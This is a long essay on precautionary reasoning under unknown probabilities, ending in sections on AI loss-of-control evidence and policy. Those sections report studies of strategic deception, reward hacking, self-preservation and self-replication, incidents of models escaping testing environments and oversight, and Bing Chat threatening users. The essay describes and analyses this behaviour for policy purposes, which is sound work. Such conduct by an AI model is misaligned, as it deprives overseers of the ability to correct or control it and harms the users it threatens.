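So far we have assumed that the precaution is safe. Now suppose that it might itself cause a loss of 1,000, and that nobody can say how likely this is.

| | Neither danger is real | Only the hazard is real | Only the backfire is real | Both are real |
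|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | −1 | −1 | −1,001 | −1,001 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome with the precaution is now a loss of 1,001, and the worst without it is still 1,000. Someone who follows maximin therefore does nothing, even if the chance of a backfire is only 1 in a trillion. Someone who follows minimax regret now also does nothing, because the largest regret is 1,001 with the precaution and 999 without it.

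By expected value, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the total probability of the loss by more than 1 in 1,000. It is therefore still worth taking if the hazard has a probability of 1 in 200 and the backfire has a probability of 1 in 2,000. Under gamma-maximin, the choice also depends on how likely the backfire could be. If its probability is at most 1 in 1,000, the lowest expected values are −2 with the precaution and −10 without it, so the precaution is better. If its probability could be as high as 1 in 100, the lowest expected values are −11 and −10, so doing nothing is slightly better.

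Advice to be cautious does not settle whether to use maximin or minimax regret, which disagree in an example Hansson gave in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way. If it will die either way, treating it gives −17, the worst possible outcome, so by maximin people should leave it alone. But the largest regret is 7 for leaving it alone and 5 for treating it, so by minimax regret they should treat it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight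 to missed benefits.

### Sunstein's objection to precautionary principles

Governments have written precaution into many laws and treaties since the 1970s. Some versions are weak, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which countries agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, point out that this version doesn't require any particular action and does little more than rule out arguments from ignorance.

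In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle. He considers them truisms, but useful ones, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll agreed that nobody should pay to limit global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He objects to strong versions, under which regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and acting is expensive. He grants that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but thinks the strong versions require very little. He argues that such a principle "leads in no direction at all".

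The second table shows why. Suppose the principle is "do nothing that might lead to a loss of 1,000". Taking the precaution and leaving the hazard alone might each lead to that loss, so the principle forbids both. Someone following maximin still gets an answer, because maximin ranks the options instead of banning every one with a bad enough possible outcome.

Sunstein's case of arsenic in American drinking water resembles the table. A proposal to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year. It might have saved over a hundred lives a year or as few as five, at roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the country, and that the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close. Their customers had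 then dug wells and drunk even worse water. A stricter limit might therefore increase some people's exposure to arsenic.

In other cases the precaution carries a different risk. Countries that give up nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos can also cause cancer. Requiring long trials for new drugs protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones for patients who need them now. Sunstein thinks that people find the strong principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, assume that nature is benign, and focus on whatever danger comes easily to mind.

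Sunstein's objection holds against the version of the principle he describes, but that version is easy to refute. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, replies that the objection rules out only versions that lead to contradictions, and that defenders can look for one that does not. Requiring stronger evidence of harm isn't enough to produce such a version. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, observes that whatever standard of evidence regulators set, the harms of a precaution might meet it too, and the principle would then count both for and against the same action.

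### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) avoids the contradiction by using maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept.

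The first table can meet these conditions. If a loss of 1,000 would ruin the people deciding and the precaution's cost of 1 would hardly affect them, they should take the precaution. The second table doesn't meet the conditions, because the precaution no longer guarantees an acceptable result. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply to it, which is better than if the principle led to contradictory recommendations.

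Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody could give reliable probabilities for abrupt changes, and estimates put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent 2% loss would mean Americans doubled their income in 2062 instead of 2060. Gardiner thinks many critics of precaution are really disputing whether a case like this meets the conditions.

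Steel objects that Gardiner's principle covers only easy cases. Almost any rule will favour a precaution that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive or might fail. Sunstein has made much the same complaint. The complaint goes a little too far, because someone in the first table who thinks the probability is below 1 in 1,000 would refuse to pay, and Gardiner's principle gives that person a reason to pay if the probability is too unreliable to trust. But most disputes about precautions are about whether the cost is small and the protection reliable, and Gardiner's conditions don't help settle those questions.

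Steel proposes putting the precaution through the same test as the hazard. He treats a precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should do. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a version of the principle. Under a requirement Steel calls consistency, a version can justify a precaution only if it does not also count against that precaution. If several precautions pass, people should choose the cheapest.

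In the second table, the version "avoid anything that could possibly cause a loss of 1,000" can't justify the precaution, because it counts against the precaution as well as the hazard. Steel would next try a version that demands more evidence. Suppose the hazard has already injured people, while the only argument that the precaution might backfire is that nobody can rule it out. A version that requires a pattern of harm then supports the precaution without also counting against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel wants people to use the least demanding standard of evidence that does this. If the evidence is equally good on both sides, no version will justify the precaution.

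Steel also discusses climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cut world output in 2050 by an estimated 1% to 3.5%, which is a large cost but not a catastrophe, so the tax passes the test. He mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as the kind of precaution that might fail it.

Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson complains that Steel never defines "catastrophic" or says how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. Steel's test also allows a precaution whose own harm falls just short of catastrophe. If a loss of 1,000 counts as catastrophic and a loss of 900 doesn't, a precaution that causes a loss of 900 could pass, and choosing the precaution with the smallest loss doesn't help if there is only one. Steel has a good answer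 to the charge of contradiction, but people who use his test still have to ask whether the protection is worth the loss.

### When to test or wait

Munthe notes that people can nearly always put off a decision and try to learn more first. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. This value depends on whether what they learn could change their choice.

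Suppose that a test for the hazard in the first table costs 0.1. It has a 90% chance of detecting the hazard if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive. People who use the test take the precaution if it finds signs of the hazard and otherwise do nothing. If the probability of the hazard is p, their expected cost is the price of the test, plus the precaution whenever the test is positive, plus the loss whenever it misses a real hazard:

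0.1 + (0.9 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)) × 1 + 0.1 × p × 1,000

| Probability of the hazard | Do nothing | Take the precaution | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 |

Testing is the cheapest option at any probability between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 119. Two people who put the probability at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 150 would disagree about the precaution, but both should want the test. Testing is often the best way to handle a dispute about an unjustified probability, because the test can be worth its price to people who will never agree on a number.

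If the probability of the hazard is 1 in 100, testing is a waste of money because people should take the precaution whatever the test shows. Even a negative result would leave the probability slightly above the threshold. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a positive result would change the decision, but it is too unlikely to justify paying for the test.

Waiting can work like a test if signs of danger will appear by themselves, but people are exposed to the hazard while they wait. Suppose the probability of the hazard is 1 in 200, waiting costs nothing, and early signs would always leave time for the precaution. If every real hazard gave such signs, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.005, compared with 1 for acting now. If 10% of real hazards struck without warning, the expected cost of waiting would rise to about 0.5, which is still lower than the cost of acting now. Acting now is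 better if more than about 20% strike without warning. If the first clear sign is always the disaster itself, waiting gives no more protection than doing nothing.

The physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere couldn't safely find out by exploding one, so they had to calculate beforehand. Slow harms cause a similar problem. Regulators often waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, many people had already breathed in enough to make them ill.

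People can delay either the precaution or the activity that might be dangerous. Delaying the precaution leaves people exposed, while delaying the activity protects them but postpones its benefits, as when patients wait for a new drug. Munthe adds that precautionary policies often delay a new activity until someone has shown that its risks are acceptable. This works well when the benefits will still be available later and someone is researching the risks.

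Steel warns against using comparisons between options as an excuse for continual delay. People who propose to wait should therefore say what they expect to learn, by what date, and what they will do if they learn nothing. If nobody is looking for that information, or it could not change the decision, they have no reason to wait.

### Pascal's Mugging

All of this assumed a possible loss of 1,000. If people can claim any loss they like, expected value has a serious problem, even for someone who assigns exact probabilities.

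In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, and puts the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal says he finds a promise of that much money far less believable.

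The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

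Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, had described it as a threat. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, his mugger will kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. Invented dangers work the same way. Suppose a stranger demands 1 and threatens a loss of 1,000 quadrillion, and people believe him to the same tiny degree as Pascal. Their expected loss from refusing is 100, while the hazard in the first table never has an expected loss above 10. By expected loss, they should pay the stranger before they deal with the hazard. If someone then finds better evidence for the hazard, the stranger can add a few zeros to his threat and still be paid first.

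Hansson's test of alternative effects removes many such stories, because it seems about as likely that some other magician will reward people for keeping their wallets. Bostrom's mugger replies that his word, though not conclusive, must count at least a little in favour of his claim. If it does, the two possibilities don't quite cancel out, and with large enough stakes even a tiny difference in probability is enough to favour handing over the wallet.

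One answer is to ignore any probability below a cutoff. Sandin and colleagues recommend this for precautionary principles, and give the example of an imaginary food dye with a 1 in 10^19 chance of causing cancer over a lifetime, which hardly anyone would want to ban. A cutoff of 1 in a billion would also let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment.

The main objection to ignoring probabilities below a cutoff is that small probabilities add up, so the result depends on how people divide up the risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists safety standards from several industries, including American aviation guidance that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Suppose airliners fly 100 million hours a year and a fault has a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of destroying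 one. A regulator who ignored everything below 1 in a million per hour would ignore this fault, which would cause about ten crashes a year. The regulator could apply the cutoff to the yearly total instead, but would then have to justify adding up the risk over a year rather than a day or a century.

A second answer is to lower the probability as the claimed stakes rise. Pascal does this at first, when he finds a promise of 20,000 livres harder to believe than one of 100. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Pascal's mistake is agreeing to one probability for every promise before he hears how large the promise is. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general "leverage penalty" of this kind, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*.

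Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss a danger probable enough to act on. An astronomer might calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth and kill eight billion people. If she had to divide her credence by eight billion because so many lives were at stake, even excellent observations might not persuade her to warn anyone. But the number of people on Earth doesn't affect the asteroid's path. Pascal was right to be more suspicious of larger promises, because a liar can name any sum, while few people can pay a large one. So the penalty makes sense when the size of the stakes is itself a reason to think that somebody made them up, but not when the stakes follow from facts that anyone can check.

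The remaining answer is to accept the result and pay the mugger. People often act on small chances of large effects. The EA Forum compares some causes that critics call muggings with voting in an election, where one vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome but might matter a great deal if it did. Someone who pays can say they are applying the same reasoning consistently.

Someone who accepts the result could lose everything they own to anyone who can think of a large number. A policy of never giving in to threats would leave muggers with little reason to make them, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* doesn't need magic either. He asks for a pint of beer in a pub and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future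 of humanity. A person who accepts the result would have trouble refusing him, or the next person with a similar story.

None of the three answers works in every case. Lowering the probability is the best reply to someone who can make up the stakes, because it explains what is suspicious about the mugger. A cutoff is a reasonable way to save time, as long as people apply it to the total risk and reconsider when the same small risk recurs.

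### An unknown probability is not a tiny one

People sometimes mistakenly dismiss a hazard as a Pascal's Mugging because nobody can justify a probability for it. In the puzzle, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver the promised happy days at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is a very confident opinion. The puzzle only works with a number that small. If Pascal had thought the chance was 1 in 100, handing over his wallet would have been an easy decision.

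Sandin and colleagues also point out that people can use a cutoff without knowing the exact probability, but they need to show that the probability is below it. In the first table, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100, so nobody can use a cutoff of 1 in a million to dismiss the hazard. Someone would first have to lower the top of the range by a factor of 10,000, using a base rate, a search or a good argument that the hazard could not happen.

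## Deciding who has to prove what

When a hazard's probability is unknown, people who dismiss the hazard need evidence that the probability is very small, and people who want to restrict an activity because of it need evidence that the probability is large enough to matter. In most disputes, each side asks the other to provide its evidence first.

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide may say its critics should prove the pesticide harmful, while the critics say the company should prove it safe. Even if both sides have read the same studies, they disagree about the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. They may also disagree about the standard of proof, which is how much evidence would be enough.

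### Why people need different amounts of evidence

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner compared two claims: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People want much more confidence in the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Evidence never makes either claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

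Write F for the harm of a false alarm and M for the harm of a missed danger. Someone with credence p in the danger should act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold is:

F / (F + M)

This restates the earlier threshold, C / L. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, taking it on a false alarm wastes C, and skipping it when the danger is real costs L − C more than taking it.

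Two people can agree on the probability of a hazard and reasonably respond to it differently. Suppose a hospital manager and the owner of a car wash read the same report, and both put the chance that the town's water is contaminated at 5%. The manager thinks that giving patients bad water would be 99 times as bad as buying bottled water unnecessarily, so she should buy it if the chance of contamination is above 1%. For the owner, closing unnecessarily would be about as bad as washing cars in bad water, so he should close only if the chance is above 50%. At 5%, she buys bottled water and he stays open.

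Other philosophers took up Rudner's argument, including Heather Douglas in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Her best-known example concerns rats that researchers had fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours, partly because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as a tumour will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and examining the slides more closely won't show whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

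As with Hansson's revolver, the costs of mistakes affect how much evidence is enough, but not what the evidence shows.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims, because they can report how probable a claim is and let other people decide what to do. A scientist also can't foresee every use of a result. A doctor giving a child a polio vaccine needs more confidence that it contains no active virus than a vet giving it to a monkey. A single verdict of "accepted" can't suit both, but each could compare the reported probability with their own threshold.

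This works well for the town's water, where the laboratory can report 5% and leave the decision to its readers. Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%. That is doubtful, because a person can have a credence without accepting any claim about it. But advisers also have to put their opinions into a form that officials can use, and the philosopher Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on roughly this basis in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. If officials use "very unlikely" for anything below 10% and "unlikely" for 10% to 33%, an adviser who wavers between 5% and 15% has to pick one of the two terms, and should consider which mistake would do more damage.

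Jeffrey's reply has a bigger problem when nobody can justify a probability, because the scientist then has none to pass on. The scientist could make one up or give a range, but a scientist who fears missing a danger will tend to set the top of the range higher. The scientist could also say "unknown". In 1976 the American health secretary took that answer as a reason to act, but another minister might have taken it as permission to do nothing. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely, so Rudner's argument applies again.

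The reply is still right that scientists can often report a likelihood ratio, a detection probability or an upper limit without a starting credence. If these don't yield a probability for the hazard, officials still need a way to decide, and a burden of proof provides one.

### Courts, drug regulators and emergency rooms

| | What someone has to prove | If the evidence is too weak | The error people accept |
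|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal trial** | The prosecution has to prove guilt. | The defendant goes free. | Some guilty people escape. |
| **Drug licensing** | The manufacturer has to prove that the drug is safe and works. | The drug stays off the market. | Some patients wait for good drugs. |
| **Emergency medicine** | Doctors have to rule out a heart attack. | The patient stays for tests. | Many healthy people have tests. |

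The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. But criminal courts reach verdicts without anyone justifying a probability of guilt. Juries don't calculate one, and judges usually refuse to say what number "beyond reasonable doubt" stands for.

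In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes Douglas's comparison of courts with emergency rooms, where doctors accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. A doctor may keep a patient for tests on a 2% chance of a heart attack, but nobody would convict a defendant whose chance of guilt was that low. The tests take hours and the patient can refuse them, while a prison sentence may last years.

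In drug licensing, requiring a company to show that its product is safe can protect people from a danger that nobody has identified. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law allowed the company to start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, despite the company's repeated complaints. She could do this even though she had no evidence that the drug harmed unborn babies. In November 1961 thalidomide's German maker withdrew it after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had injured thousands of children worldwide, but few of them were American. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling them.

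The same burden of proof also delays good drugs. Over the following years, several valuable medicines reached American patients later than British ones, a delay critics called the "drug lag". The patients it harmed were hard to identify, so officials had more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. In an emergency, American law lets the FDA apply a lower standard and authorise a product that it reasonably believes may be effective.

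Drug manufacturers can meet the ordinary requirement to show that a product is safe because researchers know how to run a drug trial. If nobody knows how to show that a product is safe, the same requirement amounts to a ban.

### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

Price's title is a slogan for the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accuses *Nature* of breaking this rule in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price takes no side on whether the danger is real, but he argues that wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm that those who dismiss it have a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise it, even though there are major figures on both sides. He asks whether the sceptics have realistically estimated the chance that they are mistaken.

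Price takes his standard from airlines. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI system that could wipe out humanity.

That figure is defensible as a condition for ignoring a danger completely, since paying attention takes little effort. Price himself recommends only a research community that studies both the near and the distant dangers of AI. But the figure would be impossible to meet as a condition for allowing a technology. By the rule of three, supporting it from a record alone would take 30 million trials without a disaster. Airlines reached it only after engineers had learned from decades of crashes. As with the flood barrier, the bar for investigating is much lower than the bar for taking the expensive precaution.

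Price considers the objection that his rule would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but nobody has justified those probabilities. He could have replied instead that nobody has shown the probability to be tiny either, which is enough to distinguish AI from Pascal's mugger.

A harder problem is that precautions can also lead to disaster. In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe places the burden of proof much as Price does. He thinks there is reason to prevent an activity that may do great harm unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. But he adds that humanity may need AI, new medicines or space technology to avert another catastrophe, so halting them could also impose an extreme risk. Price's rule then supports taking both dangers seriously but doesn't settle what to do.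 Munthe thinks a harm should count for at least as much as a benefit of the same size, and that the price of precaution must not be implausibly high. He admits that ethical theory gives little help in deciding how high is too high.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government, which they think owes an explanation to anyone whose freedom it restricts. The idea is old in liberal politics. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict liberty. A restriction definitely harms identifiable people, while the danger may not exist. And if alleging a danger were enough to shift the burden, officials could suppress anything they disliked.

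But a government that lets a dam's owner raise the water level owes the people living below the dam an explanation, just as it would owe the owner one if it stepped in. Those people bear the risk, and most of them never agreed to it.

In either case, the explanation doesn't have to contain a probability. A health inspector who closes a restaurant kitchen for two days can point to rats, say what the owner has to fix, and give the date of the next visit. Few people would ask how likely a diner was to fall ill. An inspector who wanted to close the kitchen permanently would need much better reasons.

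It also matters who can get the evidence. The owner of the dam has the engineering records, and the people downstream don't. AECL would not let hospitals see the Therac-25's code, so requiring the hospitals to prove that it was faulty would have let the fault remain. A fair arrangement would require the party with the records to show what it has checked, and the government to give stronger reasons for more burdensome restrictions.

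### Whether AI systems could escape human control

Under a European Union code of practice, developers of general-purpose AI have to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good the experimental evidence for this risk is. They define it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, and they focus on systems that actively resist correction.

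They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each experiment really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. If a study was insufficient in any of these respects, they called it "speculative", however striking its result. If a study got mostly middling scores, they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the result.

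| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a system's work) | Weakly plausible, from two studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal in new situations) | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Autonomous replication (a system copying itself) | Speculative, from two studies that disagree |
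| Situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

They conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They warn that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. The verdict is weak mainly because the experiments were limited, not because they found the systems safe. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to get evidence that would hold in real use responsibly, since a fully realistic escape test would give the system a chance to escape.

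The verdict also has limits. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so they probably included too many with alarming results. They did not work out how the properties combine, which matters because a system that deceives people but can't copy itself may be easy to switch off. Like the count of tumours in Douglas's rats, their verdict on situational awareness depends on how strict the scoring is, ranging from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

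They advise regulators not to hold every risk to the same standard of evidence, because some risks are harder to study. This is sound if it means that finding only weak evidence of a danger isn't reassuring when the tests for it are weak. But a danger being hard to test for is not evidence that it is real, and a regulator who forgot this could justify any worry.

The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and there have been incidents outside experiments since. In July 2026 a statement from Rep. Trahan's office quoted Rep. Erin Houchin as saying that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter to the Senate that cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight (ARI, 2026). The people describing these incidents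 were arguing for regulation, but the incidents are still evidence that such behaviour is not confined to artificial experiments. They are weaker evidence that a system could stay out of control and do severe, lasting harm. Insisting on seeing that before acting would mean waiting for the disaster to happen.

A "weakly plausible" hazard is enough to justify funding better tests, though an official deciding whether to ban a model could reasonably want stronger evidence. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in evaluation rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

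### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should start with rules that bring evidence to light. They are responding to people who want regulators to wait for strong evidence, including seventeen researchers who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies.

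Casper and colleagues object that regulators could wait forever for evidence if companies don't have to tell them anything. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI, and harms that are hard to measure get less attention. Casper and colleagues therefore list 15 goals for rules that would help people identify and study the risks. For example, a duty to report incidents is far less burdensome than a ban, so it takes far less evidence to justify. The seventeen researchers could accept such a duty without giving up their standard, since it commits a government to very little.

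Another part of the argument is weaker. Casper and colleagues quote a 1965 witness on tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter on AI, all calling for more evidence, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but people also call for more evidence when a danger is imaginary, as they reasonably could have with polywater, so the resemblance is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous. The available evidence may also be biased in both directions, because companies have reasons to hide harm and alarming experiments attract more attention than reassuring ones.

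Industry groups object that collecting evidence can itself cause harm. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Regulators could reduce that risk by keeping the records confidential. False reassurance is harder to prevent. If an audit would detect only 10% of dangerous models, passing it would be very weak evidence of safety, but a company could still advertise the result. Evidence is useful only if it could change a decision, so regulators should say beforehand which findings would lead to a restriction.

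### Two American proposals

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Independent organisations would do the checking. The arrangement resembles drug licensing.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress works more like a criminal trial. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to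 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

| What people can show | Approval before release | Proof in court |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous. | It stays off the market. | The court blocks it, if the danger is imminent and large enough. |
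| The model is safe. | The developer releases it after a delay. | The developer releases it at once. |
| Neither | It stays off the market. | The developer releases it. |

The proposals differ most in the last row. Suppose a model passes every test, but nobody knows how likely the tests were to catch a model that would try to escape. Under the MONITOR Act, its developer would have to satisfy the regulator before releasing it, which could keep a safe model from the public. Anthropic's draft would let the developer release it, and the Commerce Department would probably lose in court, because it is hard to prove that a risk is imminent when nobody can estimate it. A dangerous model could therefore stay in use.

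Choosing between these defaults still takes a rough judgment about probability. If holding back a safe model causes 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one causes 1,000, requiring approval is the better default when more than about 1 in 1,000 of the doubtful models are dangerous. But people only have to judge whether the dangerous share is above or below that threshold, without giving each model a probability.

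Approval works only if developers can find out what would satisfy the regulator. If the regulator demanded proof that the chance of escape was below some tiny figure, no developer could supply it, and the licence requirement would amount to a ban. If it accepted a fixed list of tests, it would approve models with dangers that the tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of another proposed framework that an approval requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. An overworked agency might delay safe models or approve dangerous ones.

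Anthropic defends its position by arguing that governments can abuse the power to block models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving the government this power, with safeguards against misuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who says courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and says the company welcomes further discussion of the standard for blocking. The worry about abuse is fair, but requiring a danger to be imminent works better for hazards like fire than for those that may give no warning.

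Mowshowitz thinks the government should block a suspect model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with AI could be permanent. Police can already arrest a suspect on probable cause, which is much less evidence than a jury needs to convict, because a court will soon review the arrest. A regulator could likewise be allowed to block a model for 30 days after a specific warning sign, such as an escape during testing, but have to persuade a court to extend the block. Officials could then act before anyone had justified a probability, but they would need better evidence to keep the restriction in place. Developers would still lose money to false alarms, and a block would do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.
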